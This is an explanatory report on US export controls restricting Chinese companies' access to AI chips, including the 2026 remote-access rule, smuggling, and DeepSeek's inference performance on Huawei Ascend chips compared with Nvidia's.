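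Kok and colleagues report that Nvidia has confirmed it stopped shipping H200s to China, even though it had received some licences. They also cite a Reuters report of 5 November that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. These chips presumably already had American licences, because the United States treats Hong Kong as part of China for export controls. The Chinese government kept them out while urging companies to use domestic chips.

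So for the H200, the obstacle at the end of 2026 was not simply a US ban. The situation was different for Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips, such as the B300, which the January policy doesn't cover. A lasting halt to all Nvidia sales would leave a large gap, because Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to an estimate by Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research.

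### How could Chinese companies rent the chips legally?

US export controls apply to goods, software and technology that leave the country or change hands abroad. In 2009 BIS concluded that the controls did not cover selling computing capacity over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Malaysian company could therefore import Nvidia chips and rent them to ByteDance. The chips stayed in Malaysia, and ByteDance's engineers used them over the internet.

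Some Chinese-owned companies may also have received chips of their own abroad. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, some people were unsure whether the older licence requirement for such companies still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did. However, data centres could keep using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, and it was unclear how many they had received in the meantime.

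Wang estimates that data centres abroad supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that this capacity would grow from the equivalent of about one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The H200s held up in Hong Kong would match 600,000 H100s in calculating speed, which is three fifths of the overseas capacity projected for the end of 2026.

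If one million H100s are 30% of Chinese companies' computing power, the total is equivalent to about 3.3 million. The projected growth abroad would then have increased their computing power by more than half in a year. This is only a rough calculation, because the two estimates come from different organisations and may not count the same things. But it suggests that Chinese companies stand to lose more by missing out on this growth than by losing the capacity they already rent.

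### What does the remote-access rule require?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to a significant amount of computing power, and this applies anywhere in the world. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly likely, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking who the customers are.

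The businesses that supply or operate the chips must get a licence, not the Chinese company that rents them. If a data centre imports chips for European customers and later starts serving a Chinese customer, its owner or operator then needs a licence. BIS decides case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban, and its effect depends on how many applications BIS approves.

A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, so ByteDance can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule also covers access through a middleman. The same restrictions apply to customers from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. They don't apply to an American company that runs V4.1 Flash for American customers, because the restrictions depend on who uses the computing power, not who developed the model.

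An exemption covers commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses which products an online shop displays. This could matter a great deal to ByteDance, which recommends videos to TikTok users, but it does not apply to DeepSeek's chatbot.

### How much computing power is "significant"?

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). It takes about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each, to reach the threshold. It takes about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

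For inference, 760 H100s are useful. If each chip holds about 1,700 conversations of 24,000 tokens, as in the earlier estimate for V4.1 Flash, together they hold about 1.3 million. They would also be enough for some training. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, with 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. This took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about two months, and would have taken about five months with 760 of the chips. But Liang estimates that the largest American models need 50,000 newer chips.

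According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance their workloads as if they were one. A Chinese company that rents 400 H100s at each of two linked sites exceeds the threshold, but it stays below it at both if the sites are independent and have no other Chinese customers.

This leaves companies room to avoid the restrictions, mainly for inference. A company can run separate copies of a model in ten unconnected data centres and send each user to whichever has space. Training is harder to divide this way because the chips must constantly exchange results.

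The rule covers Nvidia's data centre chips, comparable chips from other makers, servers that contain them, and related software and technology. It excludes the category for high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. Even the A100, released in 2020, exceeds the performance threshold for the main category. Export rules often exempt foreign-made products with only a small share of American parts, but this one doesn't. A Taiwanese company that builds servers around American chips therefore has to check where the servers are going, however little of their value comes from the United States.

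### What happens to existing contracts?

Data centres that were providing significant computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS warns that those without one may "face future export restrictions", but doesn't order them to switch off their chips. Losing access to new Nvidia chips could be worse than losing one customer for a company that wants to keep expanding, but the warning is less of a threat to a small operator with no such plans.

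Operators may also hesitate to apply for a licence. If BIS believes that an earlier rental deal already needed one, a new application could draw attention to that deal. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rental deals contestable.

The rule also makes it harder to bring chips into countries where Chinese companies might rent them or smugglers might divert them. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, but the exporter has to file reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

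### The first effects

The reactions came quickly. Kok and colleagues describe these from the first nine days after the announcement:

- Tencent warned that it might need longer to develop a future generation of its Hunyuan model. Its president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China".
- Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said a day later that the company could scale back its long-term target for expanding its data centres.
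- Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was going to serve ByteDance.
- At least two of the companies that build servers with Nvidia's chips suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia, according to Benjamin Ho, the Maybank analyst.

The Malaysian loan shows roughly how large these projects are. Outside China, a server with eight B300 chips usually costs less than a fifth of the Chinese price, or at most about $540,000. If spent entirely on such servers, the loan would have bought about 900 of them, with over 7,000 chips. That is many times the threshold, so the data centre would need a licence to serve ByteDance.

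The suspended deliveries and the paused loan are better evidence than the executives' warnings, because a server maker loses sales when it stops deliveries, while a company that expects to miss its targets has a reason to blame Washington. But the lenders and server makers may only be waiting to see how easily BIS grants licences. None of these examples shows that a Chinese company had already lost computing power it was using.

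Ho expects model development to slow significantly and the problem to worsen in the following months. He considers Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba the best prepared, because they invested early in data centres in China. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax are the most exposed, since they would have to rent computing power from competitors. Alibaba, for example, could serve its own Qwen chatbot first and charge Moonshot more for whatever is left.

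### How many chips does China get through smuggling?

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers bring into China. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That middle estimate is far below the one million H100 equivalents that Chinese companies were expected to have abroad.

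More recently, B300 servers have been on sale in China even though US policy doesn't allow companies to export them there, which suggests that smuggling continues. Their high price suggests that supply is far below demand. The remote-access rule may raise the price further if companies that can no longer rent chips abroad try to buy them in China.

Renting and smuggling can be hard to tell apart. According to Stan, US officials suspect the Singapore data centre company Megaspeed of passing on Nvidia chips. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes a suspicion that the company sold Chinese companies remote access. Moving the chips to China without a licence would have been illegal, but remote access alone was generally legal until November.

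The case also added to the pressure for tighter controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after he admitted an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia reinstated him on the 23rd. He has denied sharing sensitive information. BIS was already finalising the long-expected remote-access rule by 12 November, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, so the scandal may have sped up the rule but can't be its only cause.

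### What is known about DeepSeek's own Nvidia chips?

DeepSeek has certainly used Nvidia chips, but there is no reliable count of how many it has now. The best documented are the 2,048 H800s it used for V3, a chip Nvidia could legally sell to China until BIS tightened the controls in October 2023. Liang's reported 10,000 A100s also date from before the controls and together calculate about as fast as 3,150 H100s.

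In December 2025 *The Information* reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model with several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate such smuggling. DeepSeek was later reported to have raised its funding target partly because of Nvidia chip prices. This shows at most that it still wanted Nvidia chips in autumn 2026, not how it planned to get them.

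DeepSeek has not published how much computing power it rents, or in which countries. If it rents a lot abroad, it may have to replace that capacity in early 2027. Even if it rents little or nothing there, the rule still affects it, because companies that lose capacity abroad will compete with it for chips in China. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai among the companies whose progress could slow.

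US companies are also trying to stop Chinese developers from training on the outputs of US models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its models' outputs for training.

### Why does the US government want these restrictions?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access to chips into line with the controls on physical shipments. Chips that a company can use over the internet are almost as useful as chips it owns, so a ban on shipments alone achieves little. BIS argues that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train or run models that support military and intelligence work, including cyber-espionage, disinformation and the development of weapons of mass destruction.

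It also states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. One expert told Stan that he had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written.

Some supporters want the rule to do more than prevent military use. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it would also help protect America's lead in AI. If that is an aim, BIS has a reason to refuse DeepSeek licences even for a chatbot that helps students with their essays, because any capacity DeepSeek rents for its chatbot frees other chips for training. BIS could approve those licences if the only aim were to prevent military use.

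Nvidia objects that the controls strengthen its Chinese competitors. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. The argument also applies to rented chips, because Chinese developers who rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia keep writing software for them. If those developers have to switch to Huawei's chips, they may never switch back.

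Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument, and Beijing's refusal to let in the H200s weakens it. If the Chinese government favours domestic chips even when American ones are available, Nvidia would probably lose part of the market even under looser rules. But Beijing had less control over which chips companies rented abroad, so the argument is stronger for those chips.

Nvidia may now press it less forcefully. Its board has set up a committee to oversee national security risks and compliance with export controls. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, expects the company to be stricter about compliance because it won't want to look too close to China again.

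### What could Congress change?

Congress may soon write some of these restrictions into law. In July, lawmakers added three chip measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, the Chip Security Act would require companies to track them, and the MATCH Act would push US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

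Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that a senior House Republican released the text of the bill on 8 December and that the House could vote on it that week. They cite Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who said that the bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and oblige the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access.

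The Blackwell ban would change little at first, since these chips already can't legally go to China, but it would stop the administration from relaxing the policy as it did for the H200. The remote-access provision would have a similar effect. The Commerce Department could weaken or withdraw the current rule, which is interim and open for comments until 19 January 2027, whereas only Congress could repeal a law.

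Tracking would probably take longer to have an effect. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. This could be software that checks a chip's location, or periodic inspections of the data centre. Rehman objects that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first. The bill's final wording may differ, but if it keeps the one-year deadline, smugglers may have until late 2027 before the new checks begin.

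## Can Chinese AI companies do without US chips?

Chinese AI companies can run their models on Chinese chips at a reasonable cost, but they can't get enough of these chips, and the best Chinese models probably still need Nvidia chips for training. The best evidence comes from DeepSeek, which published figures in early December 2026 for V4.1 Flash running on Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Each Huawei chip did roughly a third to a half as much work as an Nvidia B200.

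Chinese AI companies can depend less on US chips by buying Chinese ones, designing their own, rewriting software made for Nvidia's chips, or building models that need less computation. Chinese factories can also produce more chips, and their output limits what everyone else can achieve.

### Buying Chinese chips

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and rented computing power to Chinese suppliers, according to four unnamed people cited in a Reuters report, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (AsiaOne, 2026).

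Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may shift as much as half of that, perhaps 15 billion yuan, to Chinese chips. Huawei is its largest Chinese chip supplier, but some of the money may go to Enflame, a chipmaker that Tencent backs. ByteDance will keep buying from Huawei and from Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer. Alibaba had planned to spend even more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware abroad.

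None of the three had decided how much money to move, because they were waiting to see how strictly the US government would enforce the remote-access rule. If it grants licences freely, much of the money may stay with Nvidia.

The same report contains a sign that Chinese chips can't fill the whole gap. Three of the sources expected Chinese cloud companies' total AI investment to slow, and one expected Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026. Companies that could get enough good substitutes would have little reason to cut spending while demand is growing this fast.

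### How good is the Ascend 950?

The Ascend 950DT is closer to Nvidia's B200 in memory than in computing power. The table combines figures from 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, BestHub's *How DeepSeek V4 and Huawei Ascend 950 Redefined China’s AI Chip Landscape* and the cloud company Spheron.

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B200 | Ascend as a share of B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations per second, 8-bit | 804 | 4,500 | 18% |
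| Trillion operations per second, 4-bit | 1,560 | 9,000 | 17% |
| Memory | 144 GB | 192 GB | 75% |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 50% |

Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory per second, matters most in decode, when the model writes its answer. Judging by its specifications, the Ascend should therefore do much better at writing answers than at reading long inputs.

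According to BestHub, Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027, with 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and the Ascend 970 at the end of 2028, with 4,000 trillion. Even if Huawei keeps to this schedule, it won't come close to the computing speed of the B200, which Nvidia announced in 2024, until late 2028. The 960 would overtake the B200 in memory and bandwidth a year earlier.

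Ascend 950 chips vary in quality. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) examined the 950PR, the version for prefill, and found that Huawei makes many variants of the 950 with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory. Only a fraction of the processors and memory stacks reach the intended quality. Huawei sorts both and pairs weaker processors with weaker memory, whereas Nvidia sorts only the processors. This lets Huawei sell chips it would otherwise throw away, but the number of Ascend 950s a company has can be a poor guide to its computing power.

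### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Kun Tan, who heads a software laboratory at Huawei, gave an example from the previous generation. Tan (2025), in *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models*, compared Huawei's CloudMatrix with Nvidia's NVL72:

| | CloudMatrix | NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 384 | 72 |
| Quadrillion operations per second | 300 | 180 |
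| Total memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| Total bandwidth between chips | 269 TB/s | 130 TB/s |

Each Nvidia chip does about three times as much computation as each Huawei chip, but Huawei's system as a whole is faster because it has more than five times as many chips.

Chips' combined computing power is only useful if they can share a job efficiently. V4.1 Flash is well suited to this because it consists mostly of experts, which can be spread over different chips. If DeepSeek uses eight chips, each holds 48 of the 384 selectable experts in every layer. With a large batch, each step uses nearly all of these experts, so each chip has to read about 34 gigabytes of parameters (48 experts × 40 layers × 35 million × half a byte). At 4 terabytes a second, this takes more than 8 milliseconds. With 64 chips, each holds only six experts per layer and can read them in about 1 millisecond.

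Spreading the experts across more chips increases communication, since the experts that a token needs are usually on different chips. DeepSeek's deployment guide, quoted by 钛媒体, warns that once memory bandwidth is no longer the bottleneck, spreading them further only adds communication and waiting.

Large clusters also use a lot of electricity. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that CloudMatrix draws almost four times as much power as the NVL72, and more than twice as much per operation. A company with cheap electricity can accept this, but it still needs a factory to make 384 chips for each system instead of 72.

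### What did DeepSeek measure?

On the evening of 1 December, DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips, together with figures from its own service. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes the figures as a two-hour snapshot, and 大G看科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* (2026) gives the time as 16:00 to 18:00 the same day.

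The average request had 98,440 tokens of input, which is typical of agents. 赵 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* that half of the requests received their first output token within 277 milliseconds and 90% within 459 milliseconds. The rest of the answer arrived at about 138 tokens a second, far faster than anyone can read.

The model could start this quickly because most of the input was already in the KV cache. 凤凰网科技 reports a cache rate of 97.2%, so the model had to process only about 2,760 new tokens per request. At full load each chip processed 26,030 new tokens a second. DeepSeek also gives a figure of 929,600 tokens a second including cached input, which is 26,030 divided by the 2.8% of tokens that were new. This higher figure therefore depends on how repetitive the requests were as well as on the chip's speed.

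DeepSeek compared these results with those of a competitor it did not name:

| Per chip | Ascend 950DT | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| New input tokens per second | 26,030 | about 78,000 |
| Revenue per hour | 117.9 yuan | 318.1 yuan |

赵 infers that the competitor is Nvidia's B200 or GB200, because the code supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips as well as the Ascend 950. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026), the competitor's figures come from public benchmarks, so DeepSeek compared its own live service with someone else's test results. This is weaker evidence than running both chips on the same traffic.

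Even so, the Ascend did much better than its specifications suggest. It has 18% of the B200's computing power but processed 33% as many input tokens. V4.1 Flash uses 8 billion parameters per input token, with two operations each, so the Ascend's 26,030 tokens require about 416 trillion operations, just over half of its 8-bit peak. The B200's 78,000 tokens require 28% of its peak. The Ascend is closer to its limit, so better software may speed it up less.

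### Why the gap depends on the load

DeepSeek's code repository also has charts comparing the 950DT and the B200 in decode under the same settings. A contributor to 钛媒体 read the values off the charts. In this test, 64 chips shared the experts and each conversation had a context of about 130,000 tokens.

| Conversations per chip | Ascend, output tokens per second | B200, output tokens per second | Ascend as a share of B200 |
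|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 84% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

With only eight conversations, each step involves little work for either chip, so much of the B200's advantage goes unused. As the number grows, the chips have to read more caches and do more computation, and the Ascend reaches its limit first. Going from 64 to 256 conversations raises its output by just 18%, compared with 54% for the B200. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, the Ascend's output should stay at about half the B200's. It falls well below that, so the Ascend's weaker computation must limit decode too.

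财新网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026) reports DeepSeek's claim to match the best services in the world. That claim is easier to defend for speed than for cost. Users may notice no difference between Huawei's Ascend chips and US ones, but DeepSeek needs more Ascends to serve the same number of people.

The contributor estimates that DeepSeek's live service runs about 64 conversations per chip. At that load in the test, each conversation received about 130 output tokens a second, close to the 138 in the snapshot. At 32 conversations per chip, each would have received 210. DeepSeek hasn't published the real number of conversations per chip, but if the estimate is right, a 950DT does nearly half the work of a B200 in decode and about a third in prefill.

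### Does a slower chip pay?

DeepSeek's 117.9 yuan an hour is hypothetical revenue, calculated by assuming that the chip runs at 80% of its capacity and that developers pay off-peak prices. The snapshot fell within peak hours, when prices are double, so the same work could have brought in 235.8 yuan. But requests from the free app bring in nothing, and the 80% assumption would be too high at night.

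The average of 117.9 yuan an hour is plausible given the chips' speeds, because it falls between the estimates for the two kinds of work. At off-peak prices and 80% load, a chip that does only prefill would earn about 127 yuan an hour, including cached input, and a chip that generates 8,400 tokens a second would earn about 97 yuan.

大G看科技 argues that an Ascend is worth buying if its total cost is less than 37.1% of the competitor's, because it earns 37.1% as much. 中财网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾代码 国产算力迈入经济性时代* (2026) gives monthly rents of 90,000 yuan for a 950DT machine and 335,000 yuan for one with B200s. If both machines have the same number of chips, the Ascend costs 27% as much to rent and so earns more per yuan. The article is a weak source that mistakes the 117.9 yuan of revenue for a cost, so the rents need confirmation. But they fit DeepSeek's reported gross margin of 82.9% on its API, since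 a machine with eight Ascends would earn about 680,000 yuan a month and the rent would take up 13% of that.

Nvidia chips are still attractive at Chinese prices. If each chip in a B300 server earned 318.1 yuan an hour, the server would pay for itself in about ten months, Liang's target for new equipment, even at a price of 19 million yuan. A company with limited space or electricity would also get more computing power from Nvidia's chips. But a buyer choosing between an Ascend this month and a B300 next year is likely to take the Ascend.

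### Designing their own chips

Large internet companies can design chips themselves. Alibaba plans to spend more on T-Head, its chip unit, and ByteDance plans to spend more on its own AI chips, according to AsiaOne. A company that designs its own chips doesn't have to pay another designer's profit margin, and if it knows which models it will run, it can leave out functions it doesn't need. ByteDance, for example, could build a chip around the models that recommend its videos.

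This doesn't solve the shortage, because neither company has a factory for such chips. Advanced foreign manufacturers are also becoming harder to use. Reuters reported in November that TSMC, the Taiwanese maker of most of the world's advanced processors, had suspended some orders from Chinese designers after US rules closed a way of getting chips made without individual licences. TSMC was steering these customers towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are more than a decade old and unsuitable for competitive AI chips.

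Samsung faces similar restrictions, which leaves SMIC as the main alternative. Alibaba, ByteDance and Enflame may then have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's manufacturing capacity. If SMIC's output stays the same, each T-Head chip it makes for Alibaba replaces a Huawei Ascend chip more than it replaces an Nvidia chip.

### Rewriting software made for Nvidia

Most AI software was written for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. Programmers can describe a model in a common language such as Python, but most of the computation runs in kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip. A kernel that multiplies matrices quickly on a B200 relies on details such as how much data each core can hold, and it won't run on an Ascend. Someone has to write a new kernel for the Ascend and tune it, because an untuned one will leave the chip waiting for data most of the time.

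DeepSeek has done this work step by step and published much of it:

- On 30 September it released programming tools for Ascend chips that it had developed with Huawei, as AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026) reports. They include kernels for matrix multiplication and attention, software for sending data between chips, and support for TileLang, a language for writing kernels.
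- On 20 October it released DeepInfer, the system that handles its inference, with support for both Nvidia and Huawei chips (TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026)).
- In late November it updated the attention kernels, which 赵 reports now use 98.5% of the chip's available computation in prefill and 86.1% in decode.
- On 1 December it added the complete code for serving V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips.

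Shan and Patel describe the partnership as an exchange. Huawei has no leading AI company of its own to prove that its chips work, and DeepSeek, which has leading models, can't buy enough chips. They expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027.

Other companies can use the code for free. 财新网 writes that they can now run DeepSeek's models equally well on their own Ascend chips. The public version is up to 5% slower overall than the one DeepSeek uses, according to 钛媒体.

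The kernels help less with other models. Moonshot's Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen may use a different form of attention, in which case their engineers would have to adapt and retest the kernels. A specialist told 凤凰网科技 that fitting models closely to different chips greatly increases the workload, which is why AI companies tend to stay with mature systems. DeepSeek's engineers are also unusually good at this kind of work, so a smaller company may get much less out of the same chip.

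### Needing less computation

A more efficient model reduces the number of chips a company needs, whoever makes them. V4.1 Flash shows how large that reduction can be. Its small KV cache is especially helpful on the Ascend, which has limited memory, and its high cache hit rate avoids most of the prefill work, for which the Ascend's computing power is weakest.

MiniMax has taken a similar approach. Downing (2026), in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, reports MiniMax's claim that M4 produces 1,589 tokens a second per Ascend 950DT, as many as rival models do on Nvidia's GB300. M4 moves its KV cache to SSDs because the memory on the chips is limited. But the test compares different models as well as different chips, so it doesn't show that the Ascend 950DT is as fast as the GB300. M4 may need less computation per token than the rival models, and it would presumably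 run faster on a GB300.

Efficiency can also only do so much to help Chinese companies catch up, because DeepSeek publishes its methods in detail and American companies can use them too. If a new form of attention halves the cost of inference for a company with 10,000 chips, it does the same for a company with a million, which still has a hundred times as much computing power.

### Can China make enough chips?

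Production is the hardest obstacle. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was operating at 98% of its capacity in November, according to Benjamin Ho, the Maybank analyst whom Kok and colleagues interviewed. At that level, it can raise output by only about 2% without new equipment. The figure covers the whole company, including simpler chips for cars and household appliances, so it isn't a measure of how busy the AI chip lines are. But it is consistent with the waits of more than a year that buyers such as DeepSeek face.

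SMIC can't expand freely because advanced chipmaking needs foreign machines, and the United States restricts their sale to China. Defects also limit supply. If only half of the processors on a silicon wafer work, a factory needs twice as many wafers to make the same number of usable chips. Fewer defects would increase supply without new machines, but neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes how many processors fail.

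The processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. BestHub reports that Huawei developed the memory for the 950 itself, but a manufacturer still has to produce it in quantity. The 160,000 Huawei chips that DeepSeek plans to install in Inner Mongolia would need about 23 million gigabytes if they are all 950DTs. CXMT is an obvious candidate because it makes ordinary memory chips on a large scale, but stacking and connecting them is difficult. A shortage of either processors or memory holds up the finished chips. According to a caption in AFP's report, Washington was considering further restrictions on sales of AI memory and chipmaking equipment to China.

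Nvidia had 55% of the Chinese market in 2025. To replace it, its competitors would have had to sell more than twice as much as they did, and the market has grown since. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* that the chips Nvidia supplies in 2026 provide more than 25 times as much AI computing power as Huawei's. China needs less computing power than all of Nvidia's customers worldwide, but even a tenth of Nvidia's supply would be more than twice what Huawei supplies.

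Money alone can't quickly change this. If Tencent moves 15 billion yuan to Chinese suppliers in 2027, some of it may only raise prices or divert chips from other Chinese buyers. The effect could be larger over several years, because chipmakers with guaranteed orders can afford to build factories.

### Which chips trained V4 and V4.1 Flash?

Both were probably trained mostly on Nvidia chips, but the evidence is indirect. When V4 came out in April, Huawei announced that its systems supported the model for inference, and the South China Morning Post noted that advanced Chinese models still relied on US chips for training. Huawei's Ascend 950 was not yet widely available, and its older 910C doesn't directly support DeepSeek's training format. DeepSeek was also reportedly using smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips.

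V4.1 Flash followed in September, before the 950DT's planned release in the last quarter of the year. DeepSeek could have used 950PRs or early 950DTs for part of the training, especially for reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference. Spheron mentions claims that DeepSeek trained some models on a large Huawei system, but doesn't name the models. There is no good evidence that DeepSeek trained either model from start to finish on Chinese chips.

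Training is also harder to move to new chips than inference. The chips used in training constantly exchange results, so one slow chip delays all the others, and a small numerical error can spread through the whole model. In inference, DeepSeek can take a faulty group of machines out of service and send its users to other machines. Training also needs kernels that inference code doesn't include, to calculate how each parameter should change.

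Handling DeepSeek's current traffic would also take far fewer chips than matching the largest American models. 钛媒体 puts DeepSeek's total traffic at 155 trillion tokens a day. If 97.2% of the input comes from the cache and 1.4% of all tokens are output, as in DeepSeek's late-November traffic on OpenRouter, about 6,000 Ascend 950DTs could handle the average load, though busy hours would require more. Liang thought he would need 50,000 GB300s to match the largest American models. At four to five Ascends per GB300, that is equivalent to 200,000 to 250,000 Ascends, more than the cluster planned in Inner Mongolia would have.

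赵 cites several sources who expect DeepSeek to train its next major model on the next generation of Ascend chips. If that means the Ascend 960, training is very unlikely to start before the end of 2027, based on Huawei's published schedule. Successfully training the model on those chips would be much stronger evidence of independence from US chips than December's inference figures.

### Faster self-reliance or a longer lag?

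Analysts disagree about whether the US controls will make China self-reliant sooner or leave its models further behind. Kok and colleagues report the view that Chinese chips have gone from a back-up plan to a priority. Money that Tencent can't spend on Nvidia chips is available for chips from Huawei or Enflame, and programmers who have to use Chinese chips will improve the software for them.

This forecast assumes that Chinese chipmakers can turn the extra money into more and better chips. Huawei's history gives this some support. The United States put Huawei on an export blacklist in 2019 and cut it off from foreign chip manufacturing the following year, yet it now sells a chip that can run a leading model. But this took seven years, which is too long for companies that need computing power in 2027, and the chip still does less than half the work of Nvidia's in a busy data centre.

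Shares linked to Huawei's chips rose sharply on 2 December, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026). Two of these shares had reached the daily limit for price rises five days in a row, so the rally began before DeepSeek published its figures and can't have been only a response to them.

The other forecast is that the gap between the best American and Chinese models will widen. Parekh cites a report in *The Information* that DeepSeek researchers discussed this in October. They put the gap at three to six months and thought it could grow to nine.

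The researchers' estimate of nine months was about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. They assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic would completely stop Chinese companies from doing this. Both have taken stronger measures since September, such as giving weaker answers to suspicious accounts, but they are unlikely to stop everyone. Headlines have linked the estimate to chips instead. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, for instance, presents it alongside export controls and the immaturity of Chinese chip software.

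The estimate also predates the remote-access rule, so it can't include the loss of rented chips. If distillation and rented chips both disappeared, the gap could exceed nine months. Moonshot got most of its Nvidia computing power from data centres abroad and used it to train Kimi K3. It has warned that losing this access could stretch the time between its major models from six months to more than a year. Z.ai's next major model is already behind schedule. Both companies are under pressure, but Z.ai's delay is easier to verify than Moonshot's forecast.

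Both forecasts could come true, since they concern different periods. Chinese models may well fall further behind in 2027 while the production of Chinese chips grows quickly. Whether the models then catch up depends on how much SMIC and the memory makers can expand and how fast American companies progress.

### What do DeepSeek's limits prove?

Many commentators took the November limits as proof that DeepSeek lacked computing power, and some blamed US policy. But 大G看科技 argues that the United States has not managed to hold DeepSeek back, because its model was still first on OpenRouter, it was in a position to publish its code, and its Ascend chips earn enough to be worthwhile.

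First place on OpenRouter doesn't show that DeepSeek has enough chips, since other companies process many of the tokens. 大G看科技 doesn't discuss the limits, though they are the most obvious sign of a shortage. The Ascend figures are better evidence, but they cover only how well each chip works, not how many DeepSeek has.

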